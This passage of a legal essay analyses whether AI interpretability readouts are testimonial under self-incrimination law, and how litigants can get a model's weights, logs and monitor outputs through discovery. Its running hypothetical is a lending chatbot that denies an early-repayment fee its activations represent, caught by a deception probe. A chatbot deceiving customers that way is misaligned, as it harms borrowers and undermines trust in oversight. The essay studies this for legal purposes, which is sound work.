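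These explanations are hard to reconcile. A racing heart means little until an examiner compares it with the subject's heart rate when he is calm and telling the truth, so a lie-detector reading needs additional information just as a blood sample does. Under the first explanation the reading is testimonial, but under the second it probably isn't. The court didn't have to choose between them because its case didn't involve a lie detector. A judge dealing with a deception probe would have to choose, because nobody can interpret a score of 0.97 without a lot of additional information.

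It is debatable how far the two appeals courts disagree. The D.C. Circuit called its ruling consistent with the Ninth Circuit's earlier one, since officers had forced Payne's thumb onto his phone while Schwartz had placed his own. The Ninth Circuit had said its answer might have been different if Payne had had to choose the finger. But the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?*, an article by defence lawyers, treats the decisions as conflicting, and it is right about the reasoning, because the Ninth Circuit asked whether the act took mental effort while the D.C. Circuit asked whether it expressed a thought.

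Other courts are also divided. Oregon's Supreme Court has held that unlocking a phone with a fingerprint is testimonial, while Minnesota's has held that it isn't. A US Army appeals court found the ruling in Schwartz's favour persuasive. His own case is unlikely to settle the matter because President Trump pardoned him three days after the decision (Sulkowski, 2025, *DC Circ. Cellphone Ruling Upends Law Enforcement Protocol*).

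### Will, knowledge and control

The European Court of Human Rights instead asks whether the material exists independently of the suspect's will. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had used statutory powers to make Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, answer questions about a takeover. The court held that prosecutors' later use of the transcripts had made his criminal trial unfair. It contrasted his answers with material that does exist independently of the suspect's will and that the state may therefore obtain by compulsion, such as documents seized under a warrant and samples of breath, blood and urine.

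That test is easy to apply to anything already on a disk, but it helps less with a reading that exists only because an investigator took it. A suspect's blood exists before a doctor draws it, but his reaction to a question about the murder weapon doesn't exist until someone asks the question.

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court held that the state may not subject an unwilling person to a lie detector, drugs that make suspects talk more freely, or a test that records the brain's electrical responses to words or pictures connected with a crime. It reasoned that the results convey what the person knows, so they are testimonial even if he never speaks. The court also held that the results of a voluntary test are not admissible by themselves, because the person has no conscious control over his responses.

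The Indian judges counted a lack of control against the evidence, whereas the Ninth Circuit counted a lack of mental effort in favour of the police. They differed partly because the technologies differ, since a thumb contains no memories. But the difference would matter a great deal for a readout, because a model has no control, in any ordinary sense, over what a probe detects.

Legal scholars began applying this law to brain scans well before deception probes were built for chatbots. Nita Farahany's *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012) argues that neuroscience exposes a deep confusion in the distinction between physical and testimonial evidence, and proposes four categories instead: evidence that identifies a person, evidence that arises automatically, without conscious processing, evidence memorialised in papers, photographs or memories, and evidence a person utters, aloud or silently. Dov Fox's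 *The Right to Silence as Protecting Mental Control* (2009) bases the privilege on a person's control over their own mind, which a scanner could take away even if the person says nothing.

Farahany's categories are useful because "brain reading" covers things as different as a startled reaction, a memory, and a sentence someone says silently to himself. A model's internals are harder to sort this way, because an expert looking for hidden knowledge would be searching the same automatic arithmetic that produces the chatbot's reply.

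### Four things a prosecutor might demand

Whether a readout is testimonial depends heavily on when it came into existence and on who asked the model what.

| Item | Did it exist before the demand? | Does it depend on investigators questioning the model? | Can a layperson understand it without further analysis? | Closest human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Yes | No | No | A blood sample, or an entire memory |
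| Activations logged in ordinary use | Yes | No | No | Data from a heart monitor someone was already wearing |
| Probe score taken during questioning | No | Yes | No | A lie detector |
| Decoder's sentence | Only if someone had already run the decoder | Only if the activations came from questioning | Yes, or so it appears | A laboratory report, or an interpreter |

A judge could apply the cases about human suspects to a model in two ways. If she treats someone at the developer as the suspect, the model is just an object he possesses, and only his own act of identifying it and handing it over could be testimonial. She could also treat the model as if it were the suspect, and then the type of readout matters. None of the cases supports this second approach, but anyone who calls a deception score testimony is relying on it, perhaps without noticing.

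### The stored weights

The argument that weights are physical evidence is strong. They were on a disk before the prosecutor sought them, and investigators can copy them without questioning the model. Under the reasoning in *Schmerber*, the model is only a donor, like a suspect whose blood is drawn. A file also meets the European test because it exists independently of anyone's will. Experts would still have to run the model to learn anything useful, but the justices in *Doe* thought the privilege leaves the state free to do that sort of independent investigative work.

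But weights are much more than a sample. If the police could copy a suspect's brain and question the copy, few judges would treat this like a blood test. American courts justify the privilege against self-incrimination partly by respect for a person's "private enclave", and taking a whole mind would leave nothing of that enclave. Farahany's category of memorialised evidence also groups memories with papers, which suggests that weights might count as the model's memories.

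The brain-copy argument works because a person has only one brain and can't be separated from it. The developer made the weights, can duplicate them, and earns money by running them for strangers, so it is hard to see whose mental privacy the prosecutor would be invading. The comparison with memory may also be factually wrong. A lender would probably supply its loan terms as text at the start of each conversation. The weights would then contain general knowledge of loans and fees but nothing about this particular loan, and any "knowledge" that the borrower would be charged existed only in the activations while the chatbot was composing its reply.

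The wording of the demand could still matter to a person who had to comply with it. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), which both phone rulings discuss, the Supreme Court protected a man who had to pick out 13,120 pages in answer to eleven broad requests, comparing his task to telling an inquisitor the combination to a safe. If a prosecutor asked an engineer for every snapshot that misled customers about fees, the engineer would have to make similar judgements, and handing over the files would show which ones he thought were misleading. Asking for the version running on a stated date would avoid most of that.

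### Activations logged in ordinary use

If the developer kept the activations for a sample of conversations that included the borrower's, they look like any other business record. The company made them for its own purposes before the investigation, and the privilege doesn't usually protect the contents of documents that already exist. Similarly, if a man was already wearing a heart monitor when he committed a robbery, the police didn't compel him to make the recording.

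The argument for calling interpretability readouts testimonial starts from the D.C. Circuit's description of lie-detector responses as "manifestations of testimonial thoughts". If activations are the nearest thing a model has to thoughts, the log recorded them while the chatbot was telling the borrower there was no fee. An expert would use the log to show that the model represented the fee internally while denying it, which looks more like reading someone's thoughts than taking a physical measurement.

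Even if a judge accepted all of this, the suspect would still have to show compulsion. Here the chatbot was answering a customer in the ordinary course of business, and nobody from the state had asked it anything. In *Muniz*, the justices repeated that the police may use statements a suspect volunteers. The state may likewise be able to use a diary its owner wrote freely, even if it is full of testimony in the everyday sense.

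The position becomes odder if the log no longer exists and an expert recomputes the activations from the old weights. On a strict reading of the European test, the new numbers might not count as existing independently, since they exist only because an investigator ran the model. But the expert is reconstructing something that already happened. A detective can't do this with a person, because a suspect who is asked the same question a year later has had a year to think about the answer. The human cases rely on the difference between evidence from before a question and evidence from after it, but recomputed activations can differ from the originals only by rounding errors. They should probably have the same status as the weights and the transcript, which existed all along.

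### A probe score taken while the model is being questioned

Suppose the prosecutor's expert runs the old snapshot and asks it directly whether the loan has a fee for early repayment. It outputs "no," and the probe gives a score of 0.97. This closely resembles a lie detector test, and the argument that the score is testimonial is stronger than it is for a log.

The court in *Schmerber* warned about measuring bodily changes "during interrogation", which is roughly what the expert has done. The score depends on the model's response to a question, so the model isn't merely a donor. Like the police who asked about the sixth birthday, the prosecutor already knows the right answer and wants to see how the model responds. On the reasoning in *Selvi*, the score would count as testimony if it conveyed what the model knew, even though the model never chose to reveal it.

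The prosecutor's best reply is that the 0.97 resembles the slurring in Muniz's speech, because it measures something about how the chatbot produced its "no", not the answer itself. But slurred speech shows that a man's tongue isn't working properly, whatever he is saying, while a deception score is supposed to show that a particular statement was false and that the speaker had some grasp of this. If the score does detect deception, it is about content. If it only detects a style of sentence that was common among the lies in its training data, it is more like slurring, but the prosecutor is unlikely to argue this because it would weaken the score as evidence of a lie.

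He could also point out that the score needs even more interpretation than a blood test, which favors treating it as physical evidence under the D.C. Circuit's second explanation. The Ninth Circuit gave the point little weight either way, holding that the time it takes to draw an incriminating conclusion matters little in deciding whether a suspect has communicated something. It would ask about mental effort instead, and a judge would have to decide whether a model's producing an answer one word at a time counts as effort.

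When the subject is human, the argument that a readout is testimony ought to win in most US courts, although no Supreme Court holding requires that result. The main reason is that a suspect wired to a lie detector faces something like the cruel trilemma of self-accusation, perjury or contempt, because his body may reveal a lie. That reason doesn't apply to a model, which has sworn no oath and won't be punished for perjury or contempt. A model also can't effectively remain silent. If it refuses to answer, the expert can reword the question, run it a thousand times, or alter the activations until it answers.

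A probe can be used on a model that didn't write the text, since an expert can replay one model's transcripts through another. This is like attaching a polygraph to a bystander while he reads the suspect's statement aloud, and any response the polygraph recorded would be the bystander's.

One traditional reason for the privilege does apply to models. American courts distrust confessions partly because people under pressure accuse themselves of things they haven't done. A model that will agree with whatever a questioner suggests has a similar weakness. That is a good reason to be careful with the score, but a judge could deal with its reliability under the ordinary rules of evidence without deciding that the model had testified.

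### A decoder's sentence

An activation-to-text decoder might output the sentence "The assistant is aware that a fee applies and is avoiding the subject." Of the four items, this looks most like a confession. It explicitly states a fact, as the definition in *Doe* requires, and a juror could understand it without help, so it also satisfies the D.C. Circuit's second explanation. The resemblance is stronger for an activation oracle, which starts as a copy of the model under study. Asking an oracle whether the model believed a fee applied feels much like cross-examining the model itself.

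But wording alone can't make something testimony, because then almost anything could become testimony. A laboratory could print "this man was drunk" on its report instead of a percentage, and the blood would be no more testimonial. The developer could likewise add a line of software that converts any score above 0.95 into "The assistant is lying" without changing anything about the chatbot. In its reply to Black, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a report somebody else makes about a suspect isn't the suspect's communication. The majority in *Doe* reasoned similarly that if the foreign banks produced records after the man signed his form, the only factual statement would be the banks' own implicit one, that they believed the accounts were his.

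The state can't always avoid the privilege against self-incrimination by having an expert interpret what a suspect discloses. In *Muniz*, the justices discussed *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), in which a psychiatrist interviewed a defendant facing the death penalty and then testified that he would be dangerous in future. The psychiatrist drew that conclusion himself, partly from what the defendant had left out. The privilege still applied because the state was using the substance of what the defendant had disclosed in the interview.

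This suggests classifying a decoder's sentence by where its activations came from. If investigators produced them by questioning the model, the sentence is comparable to the psychiatrist's testimony, and the arguments about lie detectors also apply. If they came from the log of an ordinary conversation, the sentence is much closer to a laboratory report on an old sample. The sentence's fluent English doesn't affect its classification, though it might strongly influence a jury.

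A decoder differs from an interpreter, although someone arguing that the model itself is speaking would probably compare the two. An interpreter translates words that a witness chose to say, and other people who speak the language can check the translation. Nobody can check a decoder's sentence in the same way, because activations aren't a language that people understand. A human witness can also interrupt to say that she meant something else. A chatbot could object too if asked, but its objection might carry little weight, since Lindsey's experiments showed that altered activations can change what a model says it intended.

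## Who could refuse disclosure on grounds of self-incrimination

Even if a judge accepted the best argument from the human cases and held that a deception score, taken while an expert questions the chatbot, is testimonial, the prosecutor investigating the false answers about fees would still get the score unless somebody had a right to withhold it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection for Acts of Production*, a claim must be personal as well as testimonial. The company that built the model might object, or the engineer who keeps its files, a customer whose conversations it has processed or, less plausibly, the model itself. Of these, only an engineer who is self-employed has much chance of succeeding.

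### The company

Under US law, a corporation can't withhold its books from the state on the ground that they would incriminate it. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in 1906 in *Hale v. Henkel*, after a company officer refused to bring the company's papers to a grand jury investigating suspected antitrust violations. The court reasoned that the state creates corporations and grants them special privileges, so it may check how they use those privileges, whereas an individual owes the state no such account.

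That reasoning doesn't fit a union or a partnership, which can exist without a state charter. The court dropped that reasoning in 1944, when it held that a labour union has no privilege because only individual people do. In 1974 it applied the same rule, which lawyers call the collective-entity rule, to a law firm of three partners. The rule would almost certainly cover an AI developer, however its founders had organised it, unless one person ran it in their own name.

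Calling a readout testimony would therefore not help a developer withhold it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court treated it as well established that the Fifth Amendment doesn't protect artificial entities. That rule doesn't depend on the age of the evidence, so it would apply to a fresh score that an expert produces on demand as well as to the old ledgers and letters in the cases.

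A company can still object that a demand is too broad. In *Hale* the court said that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, protects corporations too. The court called the grand jury's demand "far too sweeping" because it covered all the company's dealings with six others and would have nearly stopped its business, although it upheld the order against the officer on other grounds. A developer would have the same objection to a demand for every snapshot and log it has ever kept, but probably not to a demand for the snapshot that answered the borrower on a stated day.

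Some defence lawyers want the collective-entity rule abolished. An article from NACDL, the association of US criminal defence lawyers, argues that the basis for *Hale* is no longer valid. A petition also asked the Supreme Court to overrule the rule, and Francisco, Zuckerman and colleagues (2019) filed a brief in response. The court has not overruled it, so lower courts must still follow it.

European Union competition law gives companies limited protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission was investigating suspected price-fixing among plastics makers and ordered a French chemical company to answer its questions. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents even if they help to prove its guilt. But the Commission can't force the company to give answers that admit the infringement, because the Commission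 has to prove it.

If the Commission suspected two retailers' pricing chatbots of coordinating, the retailers would have to hand over any readouts already in their logs. An order to run a decoder and report whether the chatbot "intended" to keep prices high would come closer to demanding an admission. This is an argument by analogy, and the Commission could avoid the objection by taking the weights and running the decoder itself.

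EU law also gives people more protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's market regulator had fined a man for refusing to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice held that a natural person may stay silent when the answers could expose him to a punishment of a criminal nature, and it declined to limit him to the narrower protection that companies get. A trader who had built his own trading model could therefore refuse to explain it. Whether he could also refuse to hand over the model file is less clear, since the file exists independently of his will.

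### The engineer who hands over the files

In the United States, the privilege against self-incrimination usually does not protect the contents of an engineer's files, because she created them voluntarily. It can protect the act of handing them over, which admits that the files exist and that she has them. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the tax authorities demanded papers that accountants had prepared and taxpayers had given to their lawyers. The taxpayers lost because the existence and location of the papers were already a "foregone conclusion", so handing them over added almost nothing to what the government knew.

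Webster Hubbell, who produced 13,120 pages, won in the U.S. Supreme Court because the government had known so little beforehand that it needed his help to find out what papers there were. The prosecutor had given him immunity for producing the papers, then used their contents to charge him with tax crimes that the prosecutor had not been investigating when he demanded them. The Court threw out the charges, rejecting one appeals judge's view that the prosecutor could use the papers as long as they could have arrived "like manna from heaven", with no reference to who had produced them. The Congressional Research Service's *A Sketch of Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection* (2004) counted two successful claims of this kind before the Supreme Court, both against sweeping demands that made people identify, collect and organise the evidence against them.

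The rule also covers objects other than documents. *Documents and the Fifth Amendment*, a legal reference chapter, cites *Commonwealth v. Hughes* (1980), in which a Massachusetts court cancelled an order to hand over a gun. By producing it, the defendant would have told the police that the gun existed, where it was and that he had it. The same reasoning applies readily to a file of model weights.

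Suppose a man retrains an open model at home so that it gives borrowers false answers about fees, and runs the service in his own name. If a court ordered him to hand over "any model you trained to mislead customers", he would have a strong claim to refuse, because obeying would show that he knew what he had trained it to do. His claim would be weaker if the prosecutor already had the cloud-storage bill and asked for the file listed on it. If the storage company had also recorded the file's hash, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them, nobody would need the man's word that it was the right file. Police with a warrant could also take his computer without asking him to do anything.

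A person ordered to run a probe on the model and hand over the result would be creating evidence under compulsion. Courts leave the contents of documents unprotected because people wrote them voluntarily, and that reason doesn't apply to this score. However, the score is the probe's output, and the person's own assertion may amount to little more than "I ran it on this file". A sensible prosecutor would take the weights and have an expert run the probe, so a court may never need to decide whether the privilege applies.

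Employees are in a weaker position than the man working at home. Randy Braswell bought and sold equipment and land in his own name until 1980, when he turned the business into a company that he alone controlled. When a grand jury demanded the company's records, he argued that producing them would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a custodian keeps records on the company's behalf, so handing them over is the company's act. If Braswell had never incorporated, he would have had the chance to show that producing the records would incriminate him. The man with the home-made model could likewise lose most of his protection by forming a company.

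Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, objected that the majority was denying a person his own privilege because his employer had none. The majority did bar prosecutors from telling the jury which individual delivered the files, although jurors may still infer that a senior defendant knew what was in them. This rule gives little protection if the defendant is the company's only employee, since the jury would know who had delivered the files, and the court left open whether such a person must comply. In *In re Sealed Case*, a federal appeals court also refused to let a company president avoid production by pointing to the employee whom the company had named as official keeper of its records.

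An employee who has to hand over files generally doesn't have to answer questions about them, beyond perhaps confirming that they are the ones requested. The *Braswell* majority relied on *Curcio v. United States* (1957), which let a union official refuse to say where the union's missing books were. This protection matters much more for a readout than for a ledger, because any accountant can read a ledger, while a score needs an explanation of how the developer trained the probe. An engineer who feared prosecution could deliver the log and decline to explain it unless the government gave her immunity. Outside experts could work out some of the explanation from the training data if the company still had it, but probably not why somebody chose a particular label.

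### A user's secrets in the numbers

People tell personal assistants a great deal about themselves. Suppose a man asks his assistant how to hide income, and a prosecutor wants the model's activations from that conversation. An expert with a good decoder could recover some of what he wrote, so protecting the transcript but not the activations would do little for him. A user's claim to protection for the activations should therefore be at least as strong as his claim to protection for the transcript.

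A user who voluntarily typed messages to an AI assistant has a weak claim under the Fifth Amendment. If the prosecutor goes to the assistant's provider, nobody is compelling the user to do anything, and the provider can't raise the privilege for him because it is personal.

He might turn instead to the privilege for confidential communications between clients and lawyers. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, claimed it after the FBI seized 31 documents recording his exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his defence. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim in what he believed to be the first US ruling on the question. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner couldn't have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on conversations and disclose them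 to outsiders, including regulators. He found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the decision also leaves open whether the result would differ for a non-public tool or under a different privacy policy.

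Judges in civil cases have protected more, using a separate rule for material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan employment case, the defendants asked for everything about the plaintiff's use of ChatGPT. She was representing herself, and *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* quotes her reply that they "cannot discover what I think; that's my thought process." The court refused the request. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* reports that the court called chatbots "tools, not persons", so a litigant who types into one hasn't disclosed anything to her opponent.

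Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X*, went further for another plaintiff without a lawyer. She reasoned that people can expect some privacy from systems designed to encourage them to confide, much as they can from an email provider. She still made the plaintiff name the tool he had used with the other side's confidential documents, and barred him from putting such documents into mainstream chatbots. In June a New York state court found her analysis persuasive, according to Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery*. The same month, a Texas court protected most of a party's ChatGPT conversations but ordered some disclosure, according to *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) by Duane Morris, which acted in the case.

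None of this would help the man who asked how to hide his income, because he had no lawyer and no lawsuit in view and so falls outside both rules. The judges' disagreement matters to him mainly because it shows how each might treat secrets that end up in a model's weights. Rakoff counted the provider's right to train on conversations against confidentiality. By that reasoning, a confession the developer has already used for training would have almost no protection. Braswell thought such a right didn't end all expectation of privacy, and she drew on cases about when police need a warrant. Those cases may in practice be the user's best protection.

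If the assistant ran entirely on the man's own phone, no provider or privacy policy would be involved. He would hold the file himself and, like the man with the home-made model, could object to any order that made him identify it, but he would still have created the contents freely.

A decoder might also report something a user never typed, such as "the user is afraid of his business partner". The Fifth Amendment gives him no stronger claim to withhold that inference than to withhold his own words, even though losing control of it feels worse. The inference is a machine's conclusion from things he volunteered, and no official questioned him.

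### The model

A chatbot has no privilege against self-incrimination under present US law. The Fifth Amendment protects a "person" from self-incrimination, and the Supreme Court has confined this right to natural individuals. A company is a legal person for many purposes, such as owning property and suing, but it can't refuse to incriminate itself. Congress could therefore give an AI system the same legal status as a company without giving it any right to keep its activations from a prosecutor. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

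The arguments for changing this are decades old. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered an AI that managed a trust and another that claimed constitutional rights. He thought there would be very good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right ways and cognitive science confirmed that its underlying processes were relatively similar to those of a human mind. Interpretability readouts are an obvious place to look for that confirmation, but a model granted the privilege because of its readouts would then be entitled to withhold them.

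*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) argues on more practical grounds for letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. A system that can gain from trading with people has less reason to attack them, whether or not it is conscious. But these rights don't include a right to silence, and anyone who sues in a US court is subject to discovery. If a model sued its developer for breach of contract, the developer's lawyers would probably request the model's activations.

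The main objection to making an AI a legal person is that people would use it to avoid liability. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that such a person could shield the humans behind it from liability and leave those it harmed with no effective way to hold it to account.

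A privilege for models would make that problem worse. The lender's developer can't withhold its own records of how the chatbot came to deny the fee. If the chatbot could refuse on its own behalf, a developer that had trained it to refuse would gain the protection US courts have denied companies since 1906.

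## Getting at model internals through discovery

A company can't claim the privilege against self-incrimination, so the developer in the borrower's civil suit would have to resist her requests under the ordinary rules of discovery. A federal judge would consider whether a probe score is relevant to her claim, how burdensome it would be for the developer to provide, and whether the developer has it at all. The judge wouldn't need to decide whether the score is more like blood or testimony.

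### What Rules 26 and 34 allow

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A document can be relevant without proving anything by itself. A judge decides whether a request is proportional by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit.

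Suppose the early-repayment fee was $600. A judge is unlikely to make a company set up a retired model for an expert, at perhaps $20,000 for a week's work, to settle a $600 dispute. If the borrower sues on behalf of 5,000 customers who got the same answer, $3 million is at stake and the same request looks reasonable.

Under Rule 34, the borrower can request that another party produce documents and data, or let her inspect, copy, test or sample them. If it refuses or gives an evasive answer, she can ask for an order under Rule 37. Judges describe the burden of argument differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas said in *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026) that the party resisting a request must show why the request is objectionable. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about the Llama models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California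 expected the requester to show that the discovery would be "a worthwhile endeavor". The borrower would be wise to explain, before the developer objects, how she would use each item.

Rule 34 covers only items in a party's "possession, custody, or control", but control can extend beyond a party's own files. X Corp. and xAI are suing Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, and in May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ordered the plaintiffs to produce relevant emails from Elon Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. Tesla and SpaceX are not parties, but Musk is an officer of the plaintiffs and controls those accounts. A lender that rents a chatbot probably has no such control over the developer's weights unless its contract gives it a right to them. To get the weights, the borrower would have to sue the developer too or subpoena it as a nonparty.

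The lender and the developer might then each tell her to get the chatbot logs from the other. Cen and colleagues report a similar problem in *Mobley v. Workday*, where a job applicant is suing a company whose software screens candidates for employers. Workday said the data on how applicants fared belonged to its customers, while the customers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, which held the data on its own servers. She should therefore send her requests to both companies at once.

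None of this helps a plaintiff whose case ends before discovery starts. The law firm Beck Reed Riden discusses a suit that a judge dismissed early, in which xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from stolen trade secrets. Without the weights, the training data and the development history, it may be impossible to tell whether a stolen file shaped a model. A plaintiff has none of these when she files her complaint. The borrower starts with much more evidence than xAI had, because she has a transcript that says there is no fee and a bill that charges her one.

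The borrower may not know, though, that the developer runs a deception monitor. In *Kadrey*, the writers suing Meta learned of an internal database recording approvals of pirated training data only because a document Meta had produced linked to it. In a case about State Farm's claims-handling software, a magistrate judge told the parties to "identify the tools first". The borrower could likewise begin by asking for a list of every automated check that ran on the chatbot's replies.

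### Secrets and twenty million conversations

A developer will object that its weights and monitors are trade secrets. That doesn't usually defeat a request by itself, because a judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see the material and how they may use it. AI companies have still had some success with the objection, especially when they combine it with arguments about relevance and cost.

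In January 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* a dataset it had used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). In *Kadrey*, Meta had to produce the data it had used to train its models to handle questions about intellectual property, but not the raw material behind its fine-tuning data. Cen and colleagues note that the judge relied on a paper in which Meta had called the raw data "massive". In a suit against UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long patients need care, the plaintiffs got documents about the program's design and purpose, but not its source code, rules or data.

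A developer opposing the borrower would most often quote a January 2026 refusal in the *X Corp.* case. X and xAI wanted OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have built xAI's chatbot Grok into the iPhone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. It added that even if the code had been relevant, the plaintiffs would first have had to show that they had tried to get the information from less sensitive material. OpenAI had already supplied technical descriptions of the interfaces that other companies' software uses.

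That ruling came from one magistrate judge, and judges elsewhere needn't follow it. It also concerned a competitor, which could profit from seeing OpenAI's code in ways a protective order can't easily prevent. The borrower has no use for a language model's weights except as evidence. A judge would probably still expect her to ask for the log entry and the monitor's documentation before the weights.

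The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the New York copyright litigation is more encouraging for her. According to Lee, the news organisations first asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough". OpenAI proposed narrowing that to the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work only after they had accepted. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called for more argument and then rejected the proposal in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

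OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their work. Judge Sidney Stein agreed that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought these were protected well enough because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had kept, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order already covered the case. He also distinguished ChatGPT users, who had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI, from people whose phones the government had tapped.

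Stein was reviewing another judge's decision, and the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that it was "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That doesn't mean he thought every judge should have ruled that way. But in March 2026 Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These logs predate a filter the company introduced to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The borrower also wants to know how a system behaved before its developer changed it.

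Privacy would be harder to protect if a litigant asked for other customers' activations. OpenAI could delete a name from a transcript, but activations computed from the original conversation may still encode it. OpenAI could delete the name first and recompute the activations, but they would no longer be exactly the ones that produced the reply. The difference would be too small to matter for most purposes, though a careful expert would check by editing some conversations and measuring how much the readout scores changed.

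### TrueAllele: 21 refusals in 24 disputes

Litigants have fought longest over a program's internals in criminal cases involving TrueAllele, which analyses samples containing several people's DNA. It reports a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the DNA results are if a given person contributed to the sample than if he didn't. Defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to it, and the court refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

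The legal test for admitting scientific evidence made little difference. Some states use the *Frye* test, which requires that scientists in the field generally accept a method, and their courts refused disclosure in 12 of 13 cases. Under the *Daubert* test, a judge may also consider whether anyone can test the method and how often it errs, which ought to help someone asking to test it. State courts applying *Daubert* refused in all three cases, but the only federal court in the survey ordered disclosure. Courts using two hybrid state tests refused in six of seven cases.

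The two best-known decisions reached opposite results on similar facts. In the California case *Chubbs* (2015), a trial judge ordered disclosure, but the appeals court reversed the order because the defence hadn't shown a specific need for the code. The court considered the published descriptions of the method sufficient. It also counted a defence declaration against the request because the declaration showed a good grasp of the method.

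In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered production of TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. It reasoned that understanding a method doesn't show whether the programmers implemented it correctly. The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies, but 35 were done by TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, or by law-enforcement bodies, and all 36 predated the version used on Pickett's sample. The court also had the example of FST, a comparable program. After a federal judge ordered its disclosure, reviewers found that it silently dropped some of the genetic data, an error that no earlier study had caught.

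Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's lawyers inspect the code, but the court found that its conditions made a real review impossible. The lawyers would have had to read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, take notes by hand, carry $3 million of insurance and accept automatic liability of $1 million for a breach. Any developer that offers to let the other side inspect its model should expect questions about the terms.

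The reasoning in *Chubbs* would favour the developer if applied to the borrower's score, because statistics textbooks explain the arithmetic of a probe, and Google and others have published papers on how they build theirs. But the reasoning in *Pickett* would favour the borrower, because there is no paper identifying which transcripts this developer labelled deceptive, which layer it read or whether it tested the probe again after retraining the chatbot. She also has an advantage over Pickett, because researchers regularly publish the failures of deception probes on open models. He could point to a hidden error in a similar program only because another court had ordered its disclosure.

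The 21 refusals are a poor guide to her chances, however. The TrueAllele defendants were trying to challenge evidence in criminal cases, where Rule 26 of the civil rules doesn't apply and the defence generally has narrower rights to discovery. They also wanted source code, which a programmer can check for mistakes by reading it, whereas learning anything from weights requires running the model. All three disclosure orders are among the more recent decisions, so judges may be growing more willing to grant access, though three cases are weak evidence of a trend.

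### Swapping one kind of access for another

Disputes like these often deadlock because the person who wants access can't explain exactly why she needs it until she has it. Cen and colleagues observe that different kinds of access can serve the same purpose, and they propose this as a way out. A litigant with limited access to a model might make up for it with better documentation and enough computing power to run her own tests. A company that won't release its source code might share its internal test results or let an expert test the system under supervision. Judges could then ask what the requester is trying to prove and look for the least dangerous way to let her try.

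The proposed test has three steps. In the first, the judge compares what each side has in seven categories: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The request fails if the requester could already prove her claim, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the other side has.

In the second step, the judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let her reproduce the elements of her legal claim. The request passes if

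benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

The benefit is what it would cost the requester to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the harm disclosure might do to the other side, adjusted for its likelihood. In the third step, the company may offer a substitute, such as a controlled testing environment or a neutral expert. The substitute must serve the requester's purpose equally well and must not lower the ratio of benefit to risk. A company unwilling to disclose anything may instead let the jury draw an unfavourable conclusion from its refusal.

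This test is an attempt to organise existing law, and no court has to use it. It still helps the borrower see how much her request depends on what she is suing for. If she only has to prove that the chatbot told her something false and that she lost money by believing it, the transcript and the bill are enough, and her request fails at the first step. If she has to prove that the developer knew its chatbot was misleading people, she needs the monitor's records, which only the developer has.

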